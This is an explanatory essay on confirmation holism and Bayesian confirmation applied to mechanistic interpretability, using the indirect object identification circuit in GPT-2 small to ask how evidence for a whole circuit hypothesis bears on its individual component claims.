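# Confirmation holism and circuit hypotheses: how evidence for a whole circuit bears on its parts

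## What does a circuit hypothesis claim, and how is it tested as a whole?

A circuit hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how a neural network produces one of its behaviours. It picks out some of the network's components, gives each a role, and attributes the behaviour to the components working together. Such hypotheses are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions.

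Researchers usually test the descriptions of a circuit's parts all together. They disable everything outside the proposed circuit, run what remains, and compare its output with that of the full network. This tests dozens of claims at once but produces a single number, so it is unclear which claims deserve more belief after a good result or which are at fault after a bad one. Philosophers of science know this difficulty from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician W. V. Quine. Confirmation holism is the view that evidence bears on groups of claims rather than on single claims.

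H stands for the whole circuit hypothesis, and C1 to Cn stand for its claims about individual components. A stands for the auxiliary assumptions, which are the claims outside H that a researcher needs to derive a prediction from it. E stands for the outcome of the test.

### Heads, activations and circuits

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which twelve layers read from and add to in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, 144 in all, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

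Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a query there and a key at that position and every earlier one. It places a large weight on positions whose keys match the query well, and researchers say that it "attends" to those positions. A third quantity, the value, determines what the head carries over from each position. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Researchers write 9.9 for head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

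An activation is a component's output on one particular run. Activations change with every prompt, while the network's weights stay the same after training.

Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component to a later one that takes its output as input. Graphs have many edges because every component adds to a stream that all later components read. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour.

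### How patching works

The basic tool for finding and testing circuits is patching, or replacing a component's activation during a run with a value from elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it using the question of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
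2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the untouched run.
5. Repeat for the other components.

If overwriting a component shifts the answer towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching can only trace the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects only that the text is English has much the same activation on both, so patching it has little or no effect, however important it may be to the answer.

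The result also depends on the direction of the patch. In the procedure above, a researcher spoils a good run to test whether a component is necessary. One can also start from the wrong prompt and restore activations from the right one, which tests whether a component is sufficient. These tests can disagree. If the output needs two heads at once, spoiling either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't repair it, so only the first test identifies the heads. If either head is enough on its own, the results reverse.

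Ablation is patching used to remove a component's contribution. It replaces the component's activation with a reference value, which may be zero, an average over many prompts (mean ablation), or the activation from one other prompt (resample ablation). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, rejected zero because it is arbitrary and because later components may rely on an earlier component's average activation as a constant. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever they have in common.

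Ordinary patching of a head alters everything downstream of it. To test a single connection, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. They record all activations on an original prompt and on an altered one. Then they rerun the original prompt with the sending head set to its value from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen, and record what the receiving component computes. In a final run, they insert only that result at the receiver and let everything after it run normally. Any change in the output is then due to the sender's effect on the receiver along that one route.

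### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools on a task they call indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated prompts by filling fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

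A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 attention heads in seven classes do something close to this.

| Class | Heads | Role according to the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
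| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", give the same signal by way of the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
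| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when someone ablates the name movers |

The table contains claims of different kinds. That head 9.9 belongs to the circuit is one claim, and that it copies names is another. That it receives its instructions from the S-inhibition heads is a third. Written out, the hypothesis is a long conjunction:

$$H = \underbrace{C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_{26}}_{\text{membership}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{C_{27} \wedge \dots \wedge C_{52}}_{\text{role}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{L_1 \wedge \dots \wedge L_7}_{\text{connection}}$$

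The seven connection claims, L1 to L7, link whole classes. Previous token heads feed the keys of the induction heads. Duplicate token heads and induction heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads, which in turn feed the queries of the name movers. Name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers write to the output. These connections bring the total to 59 claims on a coarse count, and counting links between individual heads would add dozens more. The list of members also implies a negative claim, that the model can do the task without the other 118 heads.

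Wang and colleagues had separate evidence for many of the conjuncts, though its quality varies a good deal. For the name movers, they computed how often a head's weights, applied to a name, would put that same name among the top five predictions. All three scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for duplicate token head 0.10 is weaker. It attends from the second "John" to the first, but also to tokens in between, and unlike the other two duplicate token heads, it did not stand out on sequences of repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues call this head "fuzzy", along with induction heads 5.8 and 5.9.

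*Case Study*, an unsigned web audit of the IOI circuit, makes the same distinction between a head's membership in the circuit and its role. It considers the role of head 9.9 well supported because the evidence from the head's weights is independent of the ablations. It also mistakenly lists the link from duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads as inferred only from the order of the layers, when Wang and colleagues did patch that path.

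### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model and G the circuit. Let F(G) be the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's logit, averaged over IOI prompts, with every head outside G mean-ablated. F(M) is 3.56.

Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform like the model, so that this gap is small:

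$$|F(M) - F(G)|$$

The IOI circuit had a gap of 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so later papers often report that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave things out. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit containing only the first would be perfectly faithful and would miss half of the story. Completeness therefore requires circuit and model to stay alike under damage. For every set R of components in G, the following should be small:

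$$|F(G \setminus R) - F(M \setminus R)|$$

In the imaginary case, if R is the whole first mechanism, the circuit is now empty and fails. The model still works through its second mechanism, so the gap between them is large.

Minimality guards against padding. For every component v in the circuit there should be some set R of other components such that, once R is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference:

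$$|F(G \setminus (R \cup \{v\})) - F(G \setminus R)|$$

The detour through R is necessary because a component with a duplicate looks idle until the duplicate is out of the way.

The minimality results were acceptable but uneven. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop of about a fifth of the full model's logit difference. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the drop was only from 0.45 to 0.41, even with the best set of other heads to remove that Wang and colleagues found. Every head's effect exceeded 1% of the original logit difference, but that is a low threshold.

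The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and entire classes, and the circuit passed. Then they ran a greedy search that built up R one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, and it found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. (This figure is unrelated to the earlier 87%, which measures what the circuit keeps.) These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

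They also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit of 26 heads did, and faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the larger circuit. But random and class-wise knockouts showed much more easily that the naive circuit was incomplete.

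Wang and colleagues also ran a test outside the three criteria. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence instead mentioned John, whose name was already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

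Definitions have since multiplied. Many researchers now report faithfulness as a normalized fraction:

$$\frac{F(G) - F_0}{F(M) - F_0}$$

The baseline F₀ is the performance that remains when the relevant information is removed. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, however, and Wu and Barez show how this happens when the denominator is small. On one multiple-choice question, their model scored −0.04 with the intact prompt and −0.16 with the corrupted one. The circuit scored 0.10, so its faithfulness was 2.15.

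The meanings of completeness and minimality have also shifted. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), completeness means that ablating the circuit brings performance down to the baseline. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), minimality is the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit retains. Neither definition involves the search over subsets that caused problems for the IOI circuit, so a "complete" circuit in a recent paper may have passed a much easier test.

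### What a faithfulness score takes for granted

Researchers can derive a predicted score for the circuit, such as 85%, only from H together with A, which contains at least four assumptions.

The first concerns the reference value. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the same 26 heads with different reference values. Normalized faithfulness was 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resample ablation, and 0.906 with constants they trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

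Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that such differences are more than noise, because the reference value helps define the task. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to determine that a name should come next.

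Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know because a compiler generated its weights. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the connection looks dispensable, while zero ablation removes them, so it looks essential. The right verdict depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

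Testing a circuit also requires choosing an output metric. The logit difference compares two names and ignores every other token, although GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of only 49% on average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead measures faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the circuit's and the model's output distributions over the whole vocabulary. The score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio of circuit to model. When Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, the scores were substantially higher, and a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting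 the prompt could change the interpretation.

The choice of prompts is a third assumption. Miller and colleagues found the IOI circuit more faithful on sentences that mention the giver first than on those that mention the recipient first. An average score can also hide low faithfulness on a whole category of input. GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on this task that a circuit can score well without reproducing any of them. Zhang and colleagues found that, with mean ablation, the circuit's 26 heads matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong.

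Some researchers first remove the prompts that the model gets wrong. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that distinguish living from lifeless nouns, and kept only the prompt pairs on which the model made the distinction. For GPT-2 small, that was just under half of the pairs. This filtering is standard and reasonable, but the resulting score covers only prompts that the model gets right.

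The fourth assumption is that the researcher has divided the network into suitable units. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so a retained head could still receive input from any other retained head, whether or not the hypothesis allowed it. When Miller and colleagues ablated all connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the hypothesis specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test best fits what Wang and colleagues proposed.

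Heads may be the wrong parts anyway. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single head can serve several unrelated functions. The IOI tests also left all the MLPs running normally. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP except the first, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1. The 87% therefore reflects the 26 heads working together with the MLPs, about which the hypothesis makes no claim.

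The faithfulness score does not depend on the role claims. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "induction head" in the table above would leave the score unchanged, because the calculation uses only the list of heads and the positions at which they act.

### Credence, likelihood and confirmation

Asking what a score should do to belief in H requires some way of measuring belief. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* names two elements of the Bayesian approach: rational credences obey the laws of probability, and they change by conditionalization. On learning E and nothing more, a person replaces the old credence P(H) with P(H | E), the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule tells how to compute it:

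$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

The symbol ¬H means that H is false, which for a conjunction means that at least one of its claims is false. P(E | H) is the likelihood of H, or how probable the result E would be if H were true. It is easy to confuse with P(H | E), but the two can have very different values.

Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, as the term is used here, when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). *Confirmation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, calls this incremental confirmation. Absolute confirmation instead requires that H be probable given E. As long as P(H) is neither 0 nor 1, E incrementally confirms H exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false.

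A small illustration, with invented numbers: a researcher gives the IOI hypothesis a credence of 0.2 before the test. E is a faithfulness score of at least 85%. If H is true, she expects E with probability 0.9, and not 1, because one of the auxiliary assumptions might fail and spoil the score. If H is false she still gives E a probability of 0.3, since a hypothesis with one wrong role label may well pass, and so may a rival circuit with different heads. Then

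$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

The success has more than doubled her credence, but she should still think H is more likely false than true. If the circuit had failed the test, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.7 in place of 0.9 and 0.3 would have lowered her credence from 0.2 to about 0.03.

A starting credence of 0.2 is generous for a conjunction of 59 claims. If the claims were equally credible and independent, she would need a credence of about 0.97 in each to reach 0.2 for the whole.

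Bayes' rule also applies if we replace H with a claim about a single component, such as C1, the claim that head 9.9 belongs to the circuit. We then need P(E | C1), the probability of a good score given C1 and nothing about the other 25 heads. No ablation experiment measures this probability, because it depends on how likely the researcher thinks the rest of the hypothesis is, given C1.

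## What is confirmation holism, and how far does it hold for circuits?

Testing one claim depends on other claims. Philosophers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from this fact, and people often confuse three of them. Duhem's thesis is that a failed prediction refutes only a conjunction of claims. The Quine–Duhem thesis, as the philosopher Michael Strevens states it, adds that there is no principled way to divide the blame among those claims. Quine's holism also covers successful predictions, and holds that claims can be tested only as a group.

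### Duhem on failed predictions

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem gives an example from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from a glass plate at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. He found no bands and rejected Neumann's assumption. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one can keep Neumann's assumption by using potential energy instead.

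In the notation used here, suppose that H and A together entail E, and E does not occur. Then

$$\neg(C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n \wedge A), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \neg C_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg C_n \vee \neg A$$

At least one of the claims is false, but we can't deduce which. For the IOI circuit, the candidates are the 59 claims of the hypothesis and at least four auxiliary assumptions.

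Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its symptoms because he cannot dissect the patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Interpretability researchers can do much of what the watchmaker does, since they can read every weight and activation in the network.

Duhem discussed a kind of ablation. In his example, a physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerves contain the motor fibres cuts one and expects part of the body to lose movement but keep sensation. Duhem thought the logic of such tests was very simple, though he admitted that physiologists rely on physics whenever they use its instruments.

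He was probably too optimistic about cutting. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments in which temporarily silencing a song region in the brains of zebra finches disrupted singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, so researchers could not infer the region's own function from the loss of song. Ablating an attention head can mislead in the same way, because later heads receive an input that the model may never produce on its own.

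Duhem thought that "good sense" should guide scientists in choosing which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the theory. Biot could have changed an auxiliary assumption instead, but Duhem thought this would have shown a lack of good sense.

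*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) treats good sense, which is not a rule, as a starting point for further analysis. It gives two cases in which a simple rule would have failed. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and changed the assumption about the number of planets. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit was slightly off, but nobody found the planet he proposed. The discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

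Duhem's thesis is therefore compatible with principled ways of dividing the blame for a failed prediction, such as the formulas that Bayesians have since proposed, while the Quine–Duhem thesis is inconsistent with them.

### Quine's larger group and Grünbaum's objection

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, credits Duhem but goes much further, writing that our statements about the world "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". That body is the whole of science, including logic, and we can hold any statement true if we change enough of the others. Quine grants that in practice we would revise some statements first. If we found no brick houses on Elm Street, we would give up the belief that there are some and leave physics alone. But he attributes this to our tendency to disturb as few beliefs as possible.

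Gillies objects that the group of assumptions is never that large. Adams and Le Verrier needed many assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but not the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. The group behind a faithfulness score is also limited, even if nobody has listed every assumption in it.

Gillies also argues that some hypotheses can be tested individually. Kepler's first law states that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it. Newton's first law states that a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, but if a body speeds up for no apparent reason, a physicist can always suppose that an undetected force acted on it. Gillies calls a hypothesis holistic if observation cannot refute it in isolation. Even testing Kepler's law requires trusting the telescope, so "in isolation" can only mean without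 the other hypotheses of the theory.

Grünbaum (1960), in *The Duhemian Argument*, attacks the idea that a scientist can always rescue a hypothesis by changing the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A predict E, but researchers observe E′ instead. To rescue H, they need new assumptions A′ that, together with H, entail E′. They can get these trivially, for example by adding "if H, then E′" to the assumptions. Grünbaum argues that logic doesn't guarantee a non-trivial A′, so anyone who wants to keep H has to produce one. He also argues that the testing of physical geometry is an actual counterexample. According to Ariew, a historian of philosophy, the thesis Grünbaum attacks fits Quine better than Duhem, who claimed only that the experiment doesn't show where the error is.

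The IOI circuit illustrates why Grünbaum's demand matters. If someone counts the circuit's low score under resample ablation as a failure, a defender can blame the reference value and point to the much higher score under mean ablation. Mean ablation supplies a definite A′, and others can argue about whether it is the better choice. The large gaps in the completeness test are harder to explain away, because Wang and colleagues named no assumption whose replacement would close them.

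### Holism inside a single hypothesis

Duhem and Quine were concerned with hypotheses that can be tested only together with auxiliary assumptions. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025), argues that the same problem arises among the parts of a single hypothesis. According to his local holism, evidence can confirm the parts of a sufficiently general and substantive scientific hypothesis, meaning its non-trivial consequences, only by confirming the whole. A general hypothesis covers a broad range of different phenomena, and a substantive one is about reality and not merely a tool for calculation. Testing the auxiliary assumptions separately, a common answer to Duhem, doesn't answer local holism, because local holism isn't about those assumptions.

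Boge's main example is Maxwell's equations, which relate the electromagnetic field f to the electric current density j. He gives them the form

$$h = \exists f\,\exists j\,\big(F_1[f] \wedge F_2[j] \wedge R[f,j]\big)$$

F₁ and F₂ specify what kinds of field f and j are, and R specifies how they are related. One consequence of h is the claim c that fields of these two kinds exist, which leaves out how they are related.

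Suppose that a physicist measures the magnetic field near a wire carrying a current, and the result m agrees with the Biot–Savart law. This law follows from Maxwell's equations in a special case, so m confirms h. Boge asks whether m could confirm c on its own. He considers three ways: c might entail m, m might make c more probable directly, or m might be more probable given c than otherwise. He rejects all three for much the same reason. Someone who knows only that certain fields exist, and not what they do, has no grounds for expecting one reading over another. Then P(m | c) = P(m), and Bayes' rule gives

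$$P(c \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid c)}{P(m)}\,P(c) = P(c)$$

The relation R alone doesn't yield a numerical prediction either, because it specifies only that some things satisfy these equations, not what those things are.

Boge thinks this situation is common. The fit between the coastlines of continents is evidence for tectonic plates only when combined with the claim that the plates move. The Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change, yields no predictions until a biologist adds a causal model. He thinks this happens because such hypotheses are so general that their concepts are far removed from any particular observation. A more modest claim, that magnets of a certain kind attract or repel each other depending on their orientation, makes it likely that the next magnet of that kind will do the same, so evidence can bear on it directly.

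If Boge is right, a single part whose probability doesn't rise limits the probability of the whole. A hypothesis h cannot be more probable than any of its consequences, so if the probability of a consequence c stays at 0.3, no evidence can raise the probability of h above 0.3. The probability of h can go higher only if the success of h also raises the probability of c, which Boge allows only under certain conditions, one of which concerns rival hypotheses.

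His calculation holds only if the physicist sets aside everything she believes about Maxwell's equations. If she gives them some credence and then learns c, she should give them more, because they cannot be true without c. Normally this makes m more probable too, and then m confirms c in the sense used here. Boge could reply that the confirmation still passes through h, and he doesn't count every rise in probability as confirmation. Local holism is more convincing as the claim that evidence reaches some parts of a hypothesis only by way of the others. For circuits, the question is then whether a component claim has observable consequences of its own.

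### Underdetermination in interpretability research

Recent interpretability papers that use these ideas tend to address a different problem. Boge distinguishes "holistic" underdetermination, which is Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails, from "contrastive" underdetermination, in which the evidence fails to decide between rival hypotheses.

Hu and colleagues use the word in the contrastive sense, about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. They call these features underdetermined as mechanisms because there are other possible ways to divide up the model's activity.

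Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Quine's later work on interpreting an unknown language, not *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. When a stranger says "cold", behaviour alone may not settle whether the word refers to temperature, refers to discomfort or is a metaphor. They argue that experiments on a model likewise identify only an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the experiments cannot distinguish. They apply this to circuit discovery, where ablating a circuit shows what that ablation does on the tested prompts but doesn't establish that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

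Such arguments concern the choice between whole explanations, not whether a single claim depends on the rest of its circuit. Circuits in the same equivalence class could all match on head 9.9 while differing in much else. Hu and colleagues come closer to this question by separating causal relevance, causal role and organization. An ablation may show that a component matters without showing what it does, and even a researcher who knows what every component does may not know how the components depend on one another.

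### Which component claims depend on the rest of the circuit?

To apply Gillies's test to the IOI hypothesis, we keep the auxiliary assumptions, remove every component claim but one, and ask what that claim still predicts.

The claim that head 9.9 copies names can easily be tested on its own. It predicts that the head's weights, applied to a name, will favour that same name, as Wang and colleagues found. Their calculation makes some assumptions, including that the head attends fully to the name. But it assumes nothing about S-inhibition heads or induction heads, so the result would stand even if the rest of the hypothesis were false.

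Evidence can also count against such a claim directly. Duplicate token head 0.10 responds weakly to repeated random tokens, which is evidence against its label regardless of what the other 25 heads do. The label could still be right, because the head might detect only repeated names.

Local holism gets claims about the heads' roles nearly backwards. These claims have their own evidence, while the whole circuit's score would be the same if the heads were labeled with different roles. One reason may be that a circuit hypothesis isn't general in Boge's sense. The IOI hypothesis is about one model doing one task, and nobody doubts that the heads exist.

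By contrast, the claim that head 8.6 inhibits the name movers' attention to "John" predicts little more, without the other claims, than that the head attends to the second "John" from the last token. Many heads could do that for many reasons. To test the inhibition, a researcher has to identify the name movers first, then patch the path from head 8.6 to their queries and see where they attend. She must also believe that the name movers copy what they attend to, because otherwise a shift in their attention would have no bearing on the answer.

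This is holism on a small scale, because the inhibition claim depends on what the name movers do but hardly at all on how the duplicate token heads or induction heads produce the signal. Unlike in the Maxwell case, where neither the fields nor the relations can be tested first, a researcher can establish the copying claim from independent evidence and then use it to test the inhibition claim.

The other claims in the hypothesis range from fully local to fully holistic:

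| Kind of claim | Example | Testable without the other claims? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Head 2.2 attends to the previous token | Yes, from the attention weights | Nothing else in H |
| Operation | Head 9.9 copies names | Yes, from the head's weights | Nothing else in H |
| Connection | Duplicate token heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads | Partly, by path patching | Which heads belong to the two classes |
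| Role defined by other heads | Head 8.6 steers the name movers away from "John" | Hardly | The claims about the name movers |
| Backup | Head 10.6 takes over when the name movers are gone | Hardly | Which heads are the name movers |
| Membership | Head 9.0 belongs to the circuit | Only that ablating it has some effect | The rest of the list of members |
| Exclusion | The model can do the task without the other 118 heads | No | The whole list of members |

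One label can cover several kinds of claim. Calling a head a "name mover" implies that it copies names and that it attends to the remaining name on IOI prompts, and researchers can check both directly. The label may also imply that the S-inhibition heads cause this attention, which is a relational claim. Confirming the copying alone does not confirm the other claims.

The claim that a head belongs to a circuit is more holistic than the claim that it copies. Ablating a head on its own can show that it affects the output. But to belong to the circuit, it has to be one of a set of heads that together produce the behaviour, so its membership depends on which other heads are in the set. It can also depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. For example, head 9.0 barely passed the minimality test, and whether it belongs depends partly on whether the circuit should explain only the intact model's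 behaviour or also how the model behaves after damage.

The exclusion claim most needs a test of the whole circuit. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit one at a time cannot establish it, because a duplicate head can compensate for the ablated one. A researcher has to ablate all 118 together, as in the faithfulness test.

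## When the whole circuit passes a test, how much should belief in each part rise?

Suppose that the 26 heads of the IOI circuit pass the faithfulness test, and a researcher's credence in H goes up. Her credence in each of H's component claims need not go up as well, even though H cannot be true unless all of them are. It would have to go up under the special consequence condition, which the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed in the 1940s. According to this condition, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) lists it among the conditions that Hempel thought any theory of confirmation should satisfy.

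The rule that support for a claim spreads to its consequences is false for incremental confirmation, where confirming a claim means raising its probability. The rule still has some appeal. Seeing a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white, so under the rule it also supports the claim that the next swan will be white, as most people would expect.

### Why a part can fall while the whole rises

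Yablo and Fitelson give a simple counterexample in *When Confirmation Transmits*. Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and we learn only that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. The ace of spades is an ace, but the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1/13, because learning that it is black rules out half of the aces along with half of the deck.

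In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with tracing Hempel's mistake to a confusion between the incremental and absolute senses of confirmation. The special consequence condition holds in the absolute sense. If H has a probability of 0.95, each of its consequences must have a probability of at least 0.95. But the evidence that raised H to 0.95 need not have raised the probability of each consequence.

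A component claim can be true together with the rest of H, or it can be true while something else in H is false. Its probability is the sum of the two:

$$P(C_i) = P(H) + P(C_i \wedge \neg H)$$

A good score can raise P(H) and lower the other term by more.

In this example with invented numbers, a hypothesis makes two claims about a small circuit. The first, C1, is that one head copies the correct name into the output. The second, C2, is that another head lowers the correct name's logit, as the negative name movers do. A researcher gives each claim a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent. E is the result that the circuit, running alone, gives the correct name a much higher logit than the wrong one.

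| Which claims are true | Credence before | Probability of E | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (H) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Only C1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Only C2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

Credence in H rises from 0.25 to 0.32. Credence in C1 rises from 0.50 to 0.79, but credence in C2 falls from 0.50 to 0.37. The high logit is good evidence for a head that copies the name and some evidence against a head that suppresses it. Credence in H rises on balance because H includes the copying claim.

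Yablo and Fitelson found the exact condition under which confirmation passes from a hypothesis to a consequence. In the notation used here, it depends on the conditional claim "if Ci is true, then so is all of H", which is false only when Ci is true and some other part of H is not. Writing Δ for the change that E makes in a probability, they prove that

$$\Delta P(C_i) = \Delta P(H) - \Delta P(\text{if } C_i \text{ then } H)$$

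So E confirms Ci exactly when it raises the probability of H by more than it raises the probability of "if Ci then H". In the illustration, the probability of H rises by 0.066 and that of "if C2 then H" rises by 0.197, so the probability of C2 falls by about 0.13. This result depends on measuring confirmation by the difference between the new and old probabilities. If we measure it by the likelihood ratio P(E | H)/P(E | ¬H), we can no longer tell whether E confirms Ci by comparing the two degrees of confirmation.

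The failures can be severe. Yablo and Fitelson construct a case in which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.50 while lowering that of one of its consequences from 0.99 to 0.50. E always lowers the probability of some consequence of H, unless E was already certain or makes H certain. For example, the IOI hypothesis entails that either it is true or its circuit scores below 85%, and a score above 85% always lowers the probability of that disjunction. According to *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Karl Popper and David Miller used this fact to argue that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Richard Jeffrey objected that the disjunction isn't that part. Nobody would list such a disjunction as a component claim of a circuit, so the interesting failures affect ordinary claims such as C2.

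Evidence can even confirm a conjunction and count against both of its conjuncts. Salmon borrows a chess tournament from Carnap to show how conjunctions behave. Ten players have equal chances of winning:

| | Local players | Players from out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Suppose we learn that a woman won. The probability that the winner is a local junior rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the probability that the winner is local falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and so does the probability that the winner is a junior. This happens because the only two locals among the five women are also the only two juniors.

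The reverse inference fails as well. If we learn that a man won, "local" and "junior" both rise to 0.6, and "local junior" falls to 0.2. A researcher who has one piece of evidence in favour of each component claim therefore can't assume that it favours the whole hypothesis. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a condition under which she can: the evidence must also raise the probability that both claims are false. This seems backwards, but it follows from a rearrangement of the probabilities:

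$$P(C_1 \wedge C_2) = P(C_1) + P(C_2) + P(\neg C_1 \wedge \neg C_2) - 1$$

If every probability on the right goes up, the one on the left must go up too.

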